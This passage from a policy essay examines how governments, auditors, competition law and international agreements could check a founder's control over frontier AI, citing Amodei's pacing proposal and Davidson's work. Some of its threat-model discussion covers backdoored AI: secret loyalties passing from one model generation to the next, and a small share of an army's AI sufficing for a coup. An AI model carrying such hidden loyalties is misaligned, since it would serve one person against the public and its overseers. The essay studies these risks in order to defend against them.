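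Musk has promised to accept some outside checking. On September 29, 2026, he and leaders of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. At SpaceX the committee would have another weakness, because Musk can remove the directors on it.

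A law that made the auditors harder to dismiss would also have to give somebody the power to act on their findings. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes a proposed American framework that would require government evaluation before release. The evaluators couldn't block a model, and the company could release it if they missed a deadline, so a founder could wait them out. The paper also questions the framework's reliance on private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs and government staff might assess them faster and more independently. A founder would find it harder to dismiss government assessors, though a president could influence them more easily.

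### Amodei's plan and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law requiring embedded evaluators. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

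The wait might be the part that helps most against a founder. A secret loyalty could spread when one generation of AI builds the next, and the wait would give auditors two or three months to look for it first. Someone would have to check that the company waited, because a founder could start early on a private cluster. That is one reason to put evaluators inside the company and track how it uses its chips.

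David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would protect the companies being regulated. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but makers of many small custom models could not. He had already told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports his view that safety is the developers' responsibility.

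His objection about cost is a good one if the law covers small models. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but all the revenue of a startup that earned $20 million. If the law drove out smaller competitors, it could leave more power with the few companies that remained. Congress could avoid much of this by covering only the largest developers, as California does in its strictest rules. A law aimed at concentrated power could leave out most small models, because a small model is unlikely to give one founder control over a country. VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can still be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

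Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay, in September, by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That gives Amodei a commercial reason to slow everyone down, but Anthropic also has something to lose. VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Congress hadn't passed any of them by December 2, and until it does, any company can decline to take part.

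### More than one supplier

A government can also weaken a founder's position by buying AI from several independent developers, as Davidson and colleagues want armies to do. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A founder who threatened to withdraw a service would have less power over a customer with three other suppliers, though the ban on Claude removed one of the four.

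If Davidson is right that 10% of an army's AI systems could be enough for a coup, having several suppliers might not prevent one. Four equal suppliers would each have 25%, and an army would need more than ten to keep every share below 10%. It would be more practical to have each supplier's AI inspect the others' work and to require several officers to approve important orders. Davidson and colleagues add that contractors might all build their systems with the same company's model, so the army would also have to check which models its suppliers used.

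Competition authorities could block mergers or break up a company, but slowly. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in 2025 declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. American law doesn't forbid a company from becoming dominant by making a better product, so a founder whose company became dominant by building the best AI might not have broken competition law.

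A breakup might not separate the founder from the companies. When the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, shareholders received shares in each of the 34 resulting companies. John D. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the original company, became richer. If a court split xAI from SpaceX in the same way, Musk could control both. To prevent that, the court would have to make him sell one of them or limit his votes.

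In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose giving more power to the people who produce the information AI learns from. Journalists, researchers and others would form groups to negotiate with AI companies over payment and how the companies use their work. Governments would have to confirm that this joint bargaining doesn't violate antitrust law. Bargaining might spread AI's profits more widely, but it would put little pressure on a founder who had already copied the older material. Musk's company also owns X, which constantly supplies it with new posts.

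### Sharing access without spreading danger

The founder's advantage would shrink if other people could use equally good AI. But some abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, and a model that could help a political party find weaknesses in a founder's plan might also help a terrorist find weaknesses in a power grid. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different levels of access for different abilities:

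| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | A small group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, others later |
| AI research | The company's employees and its auditors |
| Strategic planning | The public if possible, or otherwise employees, directors, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

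They allow an ability to be locked away from everyone, but only if nobody can get around the lock, because otherwise a chief executive might be the one person who does.

The conflict is sharpest if sharing access means handing out copies of the model's weights. Suppose each organization with a copy has a 1% chance each year of having it stolen, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then about 18% with 20 copies and about 63% with 100.

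Most of these groups wouldn't need the weights, because they could use the model through a monitored service. But the founder could then cut off an opposition party just when it needed help, or quietly give it a weaker model. A company could reduce this danger by leaving one copy with an independent body that would keep the service going. On the same assumptions, a second copy would raise the yearly chance of theft to only about 2%. The founder could refuse to hand over the copy, so a government would have to make the handover a condition of a large contract or a license.

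Knowledge of how to make a biological weapon should usually be contained, because it would give an opposition party almost no protection against a founder and could kill a great many people if it leaked. The case for sharing is much stronger for strategic planning and for tools that find hidden loyalties. Defensive hacking falls in between, since defenders need time to repair weaknesses before attackers learn about them.

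Somebody also has to decide who counts as a trusted user. Anthropic itself chose the first partners for Mythos. A founder making that choice could fill the list with friends, and a president could leave out the opposition. Davidson and colleagues want representatives of all major parties to receive information about frontier AI, and the same principle could apply to access.

### Agreements between countries

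Foreign governments would also want a say, since a founder's AI could affect their citizens. VandeHei and Allen report that in late November 2026, Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold.

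A pact that required only that humans control AI would permit a system controlled by one person. To guard against a founder or a president, the pact would also have to require that several people share control, and let foreign inspectors check that they do. Governments might resist inspections of military AI, where one person's control would be most dangerous.

Davidson and colleagues suggest an agreement like the one the United States and Britain made in Quebec in 1943, which set up a joint committee with Canada to oversee work on the atomic bomb. The United States and Britain also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing of atomic information, and two years later Britain gave up its right to consent.

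Britain had little it could withhold in return. Some countries are in a better position with AI. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. The Netherlands and Germany could demand a share in oversight before allowing further exports. If a founder or the American government refused, the two countries could slow the production of new chips, but the chips already in data centers would keep running.
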